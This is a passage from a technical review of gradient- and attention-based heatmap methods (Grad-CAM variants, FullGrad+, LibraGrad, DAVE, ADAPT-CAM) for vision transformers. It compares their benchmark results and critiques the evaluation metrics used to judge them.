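FullGrad+ is not complete, even with corrected gradients, because it sums terms from every layer. In a network without biases, the terms from any one layer already add up to the logit, so if the logit is 6 and there are 12 layers, FullGrad+ produces a total of 72. Normalising the map removes the extra factor of 12, but not the effect of the repeated counting on each patch's share. The gap of 0.0 applies to FullGrad, not FullGrad+.

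Adding up layers helps with coverage in a ViT because the sum includes early layers. Some layers may not be useful, though, and Mehri (2024) argued in *SkipPLUS* for leaving out the first few.

### Results on ViT-B

The main test removes patches in order of importance, highest first, and records how often the model still makes its original prediction. Mehri and colleagues average this accuracy over the whole removal and subtract it from 100, so a higher score is better. They delete the patches from the token sequence instead of painting them black, which avoids the problem of blank patches that still take part in attention. These are the scores for ViT-B on 1,000 ImageNet images:

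| Method | Ordinary gradients | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.5 | – |
| Input × gradient | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| HiResCAM | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| GradCAM+ | 45.6 | 61.4 |
| XGradCAM+ | 38.6 | 63.9 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 |
| GenAtt, which combines gradients and attention | 58.2 | 61.6 |

With ordinary gradients, GenAtt scored far higher than all the CAM methods. XGradCAM+ and FullGrad+, which use corrected gradients, did slightly better than GenAtt with the same correction. This supports Mehri and colleagues' view that a transformer doesn't need a special explanation method once its gradients are balanced. XGradCAM+ gained the most, but its score is little evidence of how well plain XGrad-CAM works on a single layer. LibraGrad also doesn't stop a channel total from being close to zero, so the division in XGrad-CAM's weights can still be unstable.

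The modest score for input times gradient suggests that completeness explains only part of the benefit. With LibraGrad, this map contains exactly the image's own terms from the full sum, yet it scored 38.6, below GradCAM+ with ordinary gradients. FullGrad+ scored 63.1 even though it counts the output many times over. Much of the benefit must come from combining corrected gradients with activations inside the network, where a patch's vector is more informative than its raw colours.

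Results on other data were similar. Averaged over ImageNet and three other datasets, including medical X-rays, FullGrad+ rose from 48.1 to 62.8 and XGradCAM+ from 41.9 to 59.4. Across the seven transformers from the completeness test, FullGrad+ rose from 40.6 to 64.2 on ImageNet. Its average precision against object outlines rose from 43.4 to 67.9, compared with 38.3 for a random map.

LibraGrad did not improve every score in Mehri and colleagues' tests, although they call the improvement universal. On DeiT3-H, a very large ViT, it lowered GradCAM+'s agreement with object outlines from 60.3 to 46.7, while raising its deletion score from 44.5 to 48.7. On the X-rays, it lowered the deletion score of input times gradient from 25.5 to 21.6. These exceptions are a small minority of the comparisons, but they give users reason to check a new combination of model and method.

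### Which correction matters most

To find out which changes were responsible, Mehri and colleagues removed them one at a time from FullGrad+ on EVA2-S, a transformer with SwiGLU layers:

| Version of FullGrad+ | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All corrections | 71.7 |
| Without the activation correction | 71.6 |
| Without the bias terms | 71.5 |
| Without the SwiGLU correction | 67.0 |
| Without the attention correction | 65.2 |
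| Without the attention and LayerNorm corrections | 61.2 |
| Without the LayerNorm correction | 49.9 |
| Ordinary gradients | 48.0 |

The LayerNorm correction matters most, as the cancellation would suggest. Omitting it alone did more damage than omitting both it and the attention correction, so the corrections evidently interact. A user who corrects attention but not LayerNorm may therefore lose most of the benefit. These effects may differ in size in ViT-B, which has no SwiGLU layers.

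The bias terms, which gave FullGrad its name, contributed only 0.2 points. A layer's activations already contain the effects of earlier biases, and FullGrad+ includes the activations of every layer, which helps explain the small contribution. Mehri and colleagues conclude that implementations can omit the bias terms in practice. Idiap's code for the original method has a similar option, called Simple FullGrad.

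Mehri and colleagues also found improvements on *MLP-Mixer*, a network that splits an image into patches like a ViT but exchanges information between them through small MLPs instead of attention. They take this as evidence that unbalanced gradients, rather than attention, are the main problem. MLP-Mixer still contains LayerNorm and GELU, so the finding fits the EVA2-S results. Whether a model uses attention is therefore a poor guide to whether a gradient method will carry over to it, and a convolutional network with LayerNorm could have the same problem.

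### DAVE adds averaging

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, derived nearly the same backward pass while addressing a different problem, the instability of pixel-level maps. They write each layer as an input-dependent matrix L(X) applied to its input, plus a bias. The gradient of such a layer is the matrix itself plus a term that measures how the matrix changes with the input. DAVE drops this second term, which they found can amplify small fluctuations in the input.

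For GELU at x = 1, the slope of 1.08 is the sum of a gate of 0.84 and a variation of 0.24, and DAVE keeps only the gate. It also holds the attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviation fixed. LibraGrad makes the same changes in a standard ViT, so the two methods produce the same gradient for a given image.

DAVE also averages over 50 altered copies of the image, made with random flips, rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to a tenth of the image's width or height, and added noise. It computes the corrected gradient for each copy, reverses the flip, rotation and shift, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the original pixels. The averaging suppresses the grid pattern that patch boundaries leave in a single map. However, the final map does not satisfy completeness, because the averaged gradient does not correspond to any single image and the map leaves out the biases.

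Wróbel and colleagues tested localisation on 500 composite pictures, each made of four ImageNet photographs of different classes. The score is the share of positive heat that falls on the photograph of the chosen class. A uniform map would score 25%.

| Model | Input × gradient | Best competing method | DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 30.3% | 55.5% | 63.5% |
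| DeiT-III-B/16 | 30.0% | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

On ordinary photographs, DAVE placed a larger share of its heat inside the object's box than any other method on three of the four models. On the fourth, ViT-B/16, it placed 78.6% there, compared with 80.8% for Chefer and colleagues' method. DAVE also did best in a deletion test that removed the lowest-ranked pixels first. On a *B-cos* ViT, a network designed so that its weights serve as an explanation, DAVE scored 84.0% on the composite pictures, compared with 79.7% for the built-in explanation.

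DAVE was not compared with LibraGrad, and the localisation results include no score for DAVE's corrected gradient before averaging. DAVE's gain over input times gradient could therefore come mostly from the correction it shares with LibraGrad or mostly from averaging over the 50 copies. This matters to users because LibraGrad needs one forward and one backward pass, while DAVE needs 50 of each. Running LibraGrad's input times gradient on the same composite pictures would show which contributes more.

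## Testing the maps on different architectures

Researchers can use a method's formula to predict where it is likely to go wrong, but they need experiments to measure how often and how badly it does. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph, so they test for properties that a correct map should have, such as marking pixels that affect the prediction. An uninformative map can also have some of these properties, so a good score doesn't always rule one out.

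### Hiding parts of the image

The *deletion* score is the area under the curve of class probability as pixels are removed, starting with those the map scores highest. A lower score is better. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and removing the four quarters of the image in turn lowers it to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area is then 0.275. A worse map that ranks the background highest might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, for an area of 0.725. *Insertion* adds pixels instead, so a higher area is better.

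In its usual form, *average drop* measures how much the class probability falls when the image is multiplied by the heatmap, counting any rise as zero. *Average increase* is the share of images for which the probability rises.

Fake-CAM, the deliberately uninformative map mentioned earlier, does well on average drop and average increase because it equals 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, so multiplying the image by it changes almost nothing. On ResNet-50, *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* reports an average drop of 0.38% for Fake-CAM, 8.61% for Score-CAM and 32.99% for Grad-CAM. Fake-CAM also had the highest average increase. Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the pixels, so a map can't score well on them just by covering the whole image. Fake-CAM did much worse than Grad-CAM on both.

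The same paper proposes a combined score that penalises large maps and maps that change when the method is rerun on the masked image. Fake-CAM scores 0.01 out of 100, while Score-CAM scores 78.1, Grad-CAM++ 75.9 and Grad-CAM 75.3. The last three score similarly despite their large differences in average drop. On this network, the Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps contained about twice as much heat as the Grad-CAM maps, so they left more of the image visible.

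Deletion has its own weakness, because the program must put something in place of the removed pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested four replacements on a ViT-based classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. These are some of the deletion scores on 116 scans:

| Method | Black | Scan's lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
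|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

(Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights with gradients. Attention masking excludes the removed patches from the attention computation, so no artificial colour enters the network.)

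Grad-CAM is barely distinguishable from a random order with black patches, but far better than random with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that the black patches, which were darker than anything in the scans, disrupted the network wherever they appeared. The scores fit this explanation. If the network gave the same three probabilities for every scan with black patches, the average over the three classes would be 1/3 regardless of the order of removal, and all the black-patch scores in the table are close to 1/3.

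The study used a single model with 57% accuracy, so its ranking of methods may not apply elsewhere. But the choice of replacement for removed pixels also affects results outside medical scans. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, classified wafer maps, which show the faulty chips on a silicon wafer. When they replaced removed pixels with zeros, a ViT explained by Attention Rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, scored 0.221, and a ResNet-18 explained by Grad-CAM scored 0.486. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order reversed, with the ViT scoring 0.693 and the ResNet-18 scoring 0.559. Blurring a small defect can leave enough of it visible for the network to recognise.

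Comparing a class-specific method such as Grad-CAM with an attention map that is the same for every class can favor the class-specific method. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while Attention Rollout scored 0.413. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from its maps being specific to the class being explained.

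Deletion scores are also hard to compare between networks. In tests by Sahar and colleagues, all seven methods scored below 0.14 on ResNet-50 and above 0.35 on ViT-B/16. Shi and colleagues observed that the ViT can classify images with many patches missing, so some of this difference probably comes from that ability rather than from worse heatmaps. A score for random removal on each network would help to separate these two causes.

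### Comparing the map with the object

The *pointing game* counts a hit if the hottest pixel falls on the object, or inside a box around it, and ignores the rest of the map. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) gives two examples that both count as hits. In one, 61.6% of the heat was on the target object, a zebra. In the other, only 14.7% was on the target, a person.

Their alternative, the *Weighting Game*, measures the share of heat inside a slightly widened outline of the object. The *energy-based pointing game* also measures the share inside the outline. Both use the whole map, but beating a random map doesn't prove that the method has found the object. Photographs often have their subject in the centre, so a fixed blob in the middle of every image would also beat a random map.

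An object's outline shows where the object is, but the network may have used other pixels. Jia and colleagues trained a small ViT to recognise defective products in photographs and found that overlap and deletion scores favoured different methods. Attention Rollout overlapped the defects better than RISE (0.244 against 0.116), but RISE had the better deletion score (0.656 against 0.770, where lower is better). A user looking for the defect would therefore choose Attention Rollout, though there is some reason to choose RISE when checking what the model relied on.

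### Small changes and randomised weights

A map that never changes gets a perfect score on *max-sensitivity*, the stability measure used earlier for Grad-CAM++, so a low value is good only if the map is also informative. On the wafer images, Jia and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, were usually almost identical after small rotations, shifts and added noise. But the maps did no better than random on deletion, and they highlighted much the same part of the wafer whatever the defect looked like.

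A *randomised-weight check* replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the heatmap. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced such checks in 2018. According to Raatikainen and Rahtu, most of the methods tested behaved much like edge detectors, but Grad-CAM was among the exceptions.

A map can pass the randomised-weight check without being faithful. Score-CAM can produce a map from a ViT's final patch tokens, which a class-token classifier never uses. Randomising the weights would change both the tokens and the scores of the masked images, so the map would probably change and pass, even though it displays values that had no effect on the prediction. None of the studies covered in the rest of this section ran this check on a transformer.

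### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 13 explanation methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids. Six methods use gradients at the pixels, two are Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, two use attention, and three hide parts of the image. They ran the attention methods only on ViT-B/16. They took the images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, and used each map to explain the predicted class.

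The CAM methods used the final feature map on every network except ViT-B/16, where they used the first LayerNorm of the last block. The two "point" columns below give the share of images in which the hottest pixel fell inside the object's box. The "heat" columns give the average share of heat inside the object's outline. VarGrad, a gradient method included for comparison, measures how much each pixel's gradient varies when noise is added to the image.

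| Network | Grad-CAM, point | Grad-CAM++, point | Grad-CAM, heat | Grad-CAM++, heat | VarGrad, heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
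| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point would fall inside the box about 60% of the time. The outlines cover only 18%, so the heat scores can better distinguish good maps from bad ones. Swin-B has a perfect pointing score even though about half the heat in its map falls outside the object.

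Grad-CAM located objects about as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50 by both measures. Grad-CAM++ scored below chance for pointing on ViT-B/16, but its heat score was still more than twice chance. Its hottest point often missed the object even though much of the heat was on the object. This fits the earlier finding that a few extreme coefficients can dominate a Grad-CAM++ map.

The score of 0.80 for Grad-CAM++ on MaxViT-S is doubtful. In the separate stability test, Grad-CAM++ gave constant maps for 78 of 100 images on this network. A constant map has no single highest point, so its score depends on how the program breaks ties. The two tests used different implementations, so the main benchmark may have had fewer constant maps.

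Nishankar and colleagues state that every metric covers 1,000 images, but some of the pointing scores look as if they came from about 50. For the five networks from PVT-v2 to EfficientViT-B2, 53 of the 55 pointing scores across all methods are multiples of 0.02, as one would expect with 50 images. A score near 0.6 would then have a standard error of about 0.07, so EfficientViT-B1's 0.70 wouldn't be clearly above chance. The heat scores don't have this pattern, and they also fall sharply on EfficientViT.

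Nishankar and colleagues tested whether the ranking of methods on one network predicts the ranking on another by calculating the rank correlation of the methods' pointing scores for every pair of networks. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings would average 0. The average across all pairs was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was 0.17.

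Part of the disagreement may be noise. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92, so small differences decided their order. The heat scores suggest that some rankings carry over well between networks. Among the four pixel-gradient methods with heat scores, VarGrad was first or tied for first on all eight networks. But compared with Grad-CAM, it ranged from well behind on ViT-B/16 to far ahead on EfficientViT-B2.

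### Why the faithfulness scores settle little

Localisation can't show whether a map is faithful, so the benchmark also included *faithfulness correlation*. This test changes a random set of pixels, records the change in the output, and repeats this 20 times per image. It then correlates the output changes with the amount of heat on the changed pixels. A faithful map should have a high correlation.

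Every average was between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57). This is unsurprising because each trial changed only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent of the network's input. If heat and output changes were unrelated, correlations based on 20 trials would have a standard deviation of about 0.23. The actual standard deviation across images was between 0.22 and 0.25. The scores therefore look like noise and provide no evidence for or against any of the maps.

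A related measure, the *faithfulness estimate*, separated the methods somewhat better, but the result wasn't significant after correcting for the five metrics tested (p = 0.055). It also conflicted with the localisation results: Grad-CAM scored 0.149 on EfficientViT-B1, where it located objects poorly, and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, where it located them best. One of the two measures must be misleading about what the maps explain, but the benchmark doesn't show which one.

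The remaining metrics are of limited help. *Sparseness* measures how concentrated the heat is, but it also depends on the map's resolution. CAM is faster to compute. Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per map, compared with 670 for RISE and about 11,000 for occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image.

### What follows the feature map in EfficientViT

Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to *linear attention*, a form of attention that needs less computation because the amount grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. They argue that linear attention spreads the features out by giving every position information from the whole image. On 20 images, the strength of the final features varied less across positions in EfficientViT (coefficient of variation 0.29) than in Swin (0.56).

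This explanation is incomplete because EfficientViT isn't the only model that combines information from across the whole image. ViT-B/16 does so in every block, and Swin does so in its last stage. MobileViT-v2 also uses a form of attention with linear complexity, but Grad-CAM's pointing score on it was 1.00.

The networks also differ in what comes after the feature map. The benchmark used the versions in timm, a public library of image models, which have these steps between the tapped layer and the logit:

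| Network | Steps from the tapped layer to the logit | Same gradient at every position? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 | average, linear layer | yes |
| MaxViT-S | average, LayerNorm, linear layer, tanh, linear layer | yes |
| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | 1×1 convolution, batch normalisation and Hardswish at each position; average; linear layer, LayerNorm, Hardswish, linear layer | no |
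| ViT-B/16 | attention and MLP of the last block, final LayerNorm, linear layer | no |

(Tanh and Hardswish are nonlinear functions. Hardswish gives zero for inputs below −3, leaves inputs above 3 unchanged, and follows a curve in between.)

EfficientViT has no attention between its feature map and its logit, but it applies a nonlinear step before the average. The network can therefore use the same channel differently at different positions, which Grad-CAM can't represent because it assigns each channel a single weight.

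In a small example of how this could move the heat off the object, a channel has a value of −5 on a dog and 4 at each of three background positions. The 1×1 convolution makes two copies of the channel, one with its sign reversed. After Hardswish, the reversed copy is 5 on the dog and 0 elsewhere, and the other copy is 0 on the dog and 4 elsewhere. If we ignore the later steps and the class weights are 1 for the reversed copy and 0.5 for the other, the dog contributes 5 and each background position contributes 2.

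The gradients for the original channel are −1 on the dog and 0.5 at each of the three background positions, so their mean is 0.125. Grad-CAM's map is therefore −0.625 on the dog, which the ReLU sets to zero, and 0.5 at each background position. Grad-CAM colours only the background, even though the dog supplied the most evidence. HiResCAM gives the correct values, 5 on the dog and 2 at each background position.

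The head might also help explain why Grad-CAM was unstable on EfficientViT, but uneven gradients don't always ruin a map. Grad-CAM located objects well on ViT-B/16 despite them. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that the features themselves are spread out. Moving the tap to just after the first Hardswish, where every position has the same gradient, could help decide between the two explanations. If Grad-CAM's heat returned to the object, the head would be the main cause. If it stayed in the background, the cause would probably be the spread-out features.

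VarGrad, a pixel-gradient method, placed 57% of its heat on the object in EfficientViT-B2, its second-highest share across the networks. The network therefore seems to respond to the object, and the problem lies in how CAM uses the network's final feature map.

### Wafer maps with a blank grid and a four-cell grid

Jia and colleagues' wafer study seems to contradict the good result for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16. They trained four small networks from scratch on 64×64-pixel wafer maps and compared each method's deletion score with that of a random order. These scores come from one trained copy of each network and 198 images:

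| Network and method | Heatmap order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.480 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM doesn't suit the way a ViT reads out its class. But they applied it to the last encoder layer, whose final patch tokens have no gradient, and the ViT example they print is blank. A blank map doesn't rank the pixels, so a near-random score is expected. The result doesn't show how Grad-CAM performs at the first LayerNorm of the last block, where it worked in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark.

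Grad-CAM was also close to random on the two convolutional networks, where the gradient wasn't zero. Low resolution is a likely reason. Swin-Tiny's final feature map has only 2×2 positions for such a small image, and ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 normally shrink an image by the same factor of 32. A heatmap with four values can pick out a quarter of the wafer but not a scratch or a ring. The printed maps are consistent with this, since they show broad blobs covering the same quadrant for many kinds of defect.

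The networks did respond to particular pixels. RISE, which used an 8×8 grid of masks, had deletion scores between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks. RISE has some advantage here because it finds important pixels by hiding them, and the deletion test also hides pixels.

On 256×256-pixel product photographs, where the final grid has 8×8 positions, Grad-CAM had better (lower) deletion scores than RISE on all three networks with a spatial grid. On Swin-Tiny, for example, Grad-CAM scored 0.509 and RISE scored 0.709. The networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet this time, so the larger grid may not be the only reason.

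Jia and colleagues advise choosing a method by whether the network reads out the class from a spatial grid or a class token, not by whether it is a transformer. The formulas do support this broader conclusion, which groups Swin with the convolutional networks. However, the wafer results are weak evidence for it because of the blank ViT map and the four-cell grids.

### XGrad-CAM, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM on ViT and Swin

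Nishankar and colleagues tested only one of the six variants, Grad-CAM++. Raatikainen and Rahtu had tested it and three of the others in 2022, on two convolutional networks and two transformers. They retrained only the last layer of each network to recognise the objects in COCO, a collection of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. These are the average percentages of heat inside the outlines of the chosen class:

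| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/32 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 14.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 20.4 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 13.2 |
| XGrad-CAM | 30.5 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| LayerCAM | 20.3 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 22.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 22.2 |

The ResNet-50 results match the formulas for a pooled linear head. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM are identical, as expected. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM differ by 0.1 points, and they should be nearly identical if the extra term in the Grad-CAM++ denominator is small.

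XGrad-CAM did about as badly on the transformers as its formula predicts. Raatikainen and Rahtu also simulated slow camera movements and correlated the heatmaps of consecutive frames. XGrad-CAM's correlation was 0.961 on ResNet-50 but only 0.073 on ViT-B/32 and 0.072 on Swin-T. Grad-CAM's was 0.966 on ViT-B/32 and 0.878 on Swin-T, so most of XGrad-CAM's instability must come from its weights. Dividing by channel totals close to zero would make those weights unstable.

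The poor results on Swin-T may depend on which layer the maps were taken from. Raatikainen and Rahtu used the first LayerNorm of the last block, which misses what the residual connection carries to the classifier, and Grad-CAM did worse than randomly spread heat. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, which used Swin-B's final LayerNorm, Grad-CAM placed 51% of its heat on the object, against a chance level of 18%. The two studies used different model sizes and images, so measuring the effect of the layer would require testing both layers on the same network.

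LayerCAM had the highest score on ViT-B/32, although it discards some of the evidence in channels with negative values. For objects that covered less than 10% of the image, it scored 13.8%, compared with 8.8% for Grad-CAM on the same network and 11.9% for the best method on ResNet-50. It may have done better because a patch's gradient at this layer tends to grow with the attention the patch receives from the class token. LayerCAM keeps these differences between patches, which Grad-CAM averages out. Keeping them would help to locate the object but wouldn't recover the discarded evidence, and a localisation test can't detect that loss.

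Ablation-CAM's scores on the transformers are hard to interpret. Raatikainen and Rahtu used the pytorch-grad-cam library, so the very large negative replacement value described earlier may have affected Ablation-CAM's weights. They didn't test the method's stability because it took too long to run.

### ADAPT-CAM on DINOv2 and ViT-B/16

Sahar and colleagues compared existing CAM methods with their own, ADAPT-CAM, which scores each channel by combining positive gradients with a measure of how much each value stands out from its neighbours. It lowers the score if the gradient is likely to change quickly, reduces the influence of lower-ranked channels, and then adds up the original channels using the resulting weights. It sets most of its parameters separately for each image.

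The table gives the insertion score, deletion score and average drop on 500 images for the methods not covered earlier, with Grad-CAM for comparison:

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 / 0.585 / 30.7% | 0.786 / 0.533 / 13.2% | 0.549 / 0.468 / 31.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.525 / 0.541 / 41.8% | 0.798 / 0.520 / 13.4% | 0.560 / 0.487 / 29.2% |
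| Attention Rollout | 0.727 / 0.494 / 21.7% | 0.840 / 0.319 / 8.8% | 0.804 / 0.409 / 15.4% |
| ADAPT-CAM | 0.754 / 0.352 / 19.2% | 0.875 / 0.104 / 7.3% | 0.825 / 0.393 / 11.2% |

ADAPT-CAM had the best score in every comparison but one of the nine, the deletion score on the flowers, where RISE did better. Grad-CAM++ was clearly worse than Grad-CAM on two of the three measures for ViT-B/16 with ImageNet, but about equal to it on DINOv2. The instability of Grad-CAM++ therefore does more harm on some ViTs than on others.

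The classifier might explain that difference. Meta's linear classifier for DINOv2 combines the class token with the average of the patch tokens. If Sahar and colleagues used it, the final patch tokens would have a gradient, which would be the same at every position after the last LayerNorm. The final patch tokens of an ordinary ViT-B/16 have no such gradient. ADAPT-CAM also takes its weights from gradients, so the earlier doubt about the stated tap applies to it too.

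The convolutional results may also depend on which layer was tapped. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM give the same map on ResNet-50's last feature map, as they did in the Weighting Game study, but Sahar and colleagues report different average drops for them, 54.1% and 64.9%. This is possibly because they tapped the last convolution itself, before the residual addition and the final ReLU, where values can be negative and gradients can differ between positions. Score-CAM's average drop of 48.9% on this network is also far from the 8.61% in the Fake-CAM paper, so average drops from different studies shouldn't be ranked together.

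ADAPT-CAM doesn't avoid the problem with negative channel values. Its weights are never negative and depend only on positive gradients, so reversing a channel's sign can change the map without changing the network's output. Sahar and colleagues tested each component's contribution only on DenseNet-121. Their results don't show which components help on a transformer, or whether any compensates for this problem.

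### Which variants have been tested on transformers

The evidence is very uneven across the six variants:

| Variant | Tests on transformers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Nishankar and colleagues, Sahar and colleagues, Raatikainen and Rahtu, Khadka and colleagues | a test of which part of the formula causes each failure |
| Score-CAM | Sahar and colleagues, Khadka and colleagues, and the comparison with iGOS++ | a comparison with Grad-CAM at one clearly specified layer |
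| XGrad-CAM | Raatikainen and Rahtu, Khadka and colleagues | a test at Swin's final LayerNorm |
| LayerCAM | Raatikainen and Rahtu | any deletion or insertion test |
| Ablation-CAM | Raatikainen and Rahtu, Khadka and colleagues | a test that sets channels to zero, as the published method does |
| FullGrad | Mehri and colleagues, as FullGrad+ | a test of the original heatmap |

LayerCAM, Ablation-CAM and FullGrad have been tested the least. LayerCAM's good result comes from a single localisation study, Ablation-CAM's results may be due to an implementation choice, and FullGrad+ sums different terms from the original FullGrad.

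Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a VGG-16 with a region known to have no effect on the output, but none of these studies used a transformer with such a region. Researchers could build one by preventing all other tokens from attending to certain patches in every block of a class-token ViT. Any heat on those patches would then be an error, regardless of the object's outline or the replacement colour. According to the formulas, Grad-CAM would often mark these patches because it applies weights averaged over the whole grid, while LayerCAM and HiResCAM would leave them blank.

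## Changing the method or the model when the assumptions fail

If a network does not meet the CAM assumptions, a user can switch to another network, take gradients with respect to another tensor, or use a method that needs no feature map. None of these options fixes every problem with little effort or computation.

### A transformer that pools its patch tokens

Averaging the patch tokens makes the bottleneck and linearity assumptions hold again, provided that LayerNorm comes before the average and a single linear layer follows it. The presence assumption is then unnecessary because CAM adds up exact contributions, so a negative value with a negative weight correctly counts as evidence for the class.

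Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a pooled ViT can match one with a class token, but the user has to train the pooled ViT or switch to a ready-made pooled model such as Swin.

CAM can decompose the logit exactly even when the location assumption fails. Suppose the classifier gives a patch on a dog a score of 8 and a patch of grass a score of 0, so the logit, their average, is 4. If one more attention layer replaces both tokens with their mean, both scores become 4 and the logit stays the same. CAM is exact in both cases, but the second map attributes half the logit to the grass. Training doesn't prevent this, because the loss depends only on the average.

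Karjauv trained a small pooled ViT on images of three to five geometric figures, with a label for only one figure in each image. After 32 passes through the data, the model assigned a visible figure's class to 63% of the grid cells that contained figures. After 74 passes, it did this for only 35.5%, although CAM was exact throughout. The training recipe was light, so the decline may not be typical.

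On ImageNet photographs, Swin-B predicted the right class at 75.2% of the grid cells on the object, compared with 33.7% for ResNet-50. Hiding the background hardly changed Swin-B's figure (76.0%), so the evidence on the object doesn't depend on its surroundings. The problem is that evidence spreads from the object to the background, as the earlier hidden-object test showed.

Users should also check that the classifier is a single linear layer. When Karjauv gave a ResNet-18 a three-layer classifier, its accuracy rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object cells with the right class fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. With the three-layer classifier, the scores at individual positions no longer average to the logit.

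### Moving Grad-CAM to the attention weights

A user who has to keep a class-token ViT can treat the attention weights as the feature map. The class token's row of the attention matrix has one weight for each patch. Softmax makes these weights positive, which removes the problem of negative activations.

Sun and colleagues turned to attention after a pilot experiment with ordinary CAM on a ViT. They tried classifying the patch tokens alone and classifying them after adding the class token to each one, but both versions highlighted the wrong regions. With a fixed linear classifier, adding the class token couldn't have changed which regions were highlighted, since it changes every position's score by the same amount.

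Chefer and colleagues built a Grad-CAM baseline from the last block's attention. On ViT-B/16 it has only 12 channels, one for each head, and each channel still gets a single weight, the average of its gradients. Suppose a head gives attention weights of 0.6 to grass, 0.3 to a dog and 0.1 to a cat, and the gradients of the "dog" logit with respect to these weights are 1, 4 and −5. The mean gradient is zero, so the head disappears from the map even though it carried evidence about the dog.

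Moving a method to attention doesn't help if it still averages the gradients. In a deletion test on ImageNet that tracked accuracy, the baseline scored 34.1 (lower is better), while the attention weights without any gradients scored 24.0. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of Grad-CAM on a ViT-B/16. The attention version scored 33.5, and Grad-CAM on the patch tokens of block 8 scored 26.9.

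### Giving each patch its own gradient

In one head, the class token receives o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is its attention weight for patch j and vⱼ is that patch's value vector. If g is the gradient of the logit with respect to o, then

∂S/∂aⱼ = g · vⱼ.

Multiplying by aⱼ gives aⱼ(g · vⱼ), an estimate of what patch j contributed through this head. It is the same element-wise product that HiResCAM uses, applied to attention. Four methods use variations of it:

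- GETAM, from Sun and colleagues, multiplies the attention weight by the square of the positive gradient.
- Attention-guided CAM, which Leem and Seo introduced in *Attention Guided CAM* (2024), replaces softmax with a sigmoid when it computes the attention values for the map.
- LeGrad drops the attention weight and keeps only the positive gradient.
- BiCAM, from Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keeps both signs.

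In the example, scaled dot products of 2, 1.3 and 0.2 produce the attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For this one head and the class token's row alone, the methods give:

| Method | Grass | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM on attention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GETAM | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Attention-guided CAM | 0.88 | 3.14 | 0 |
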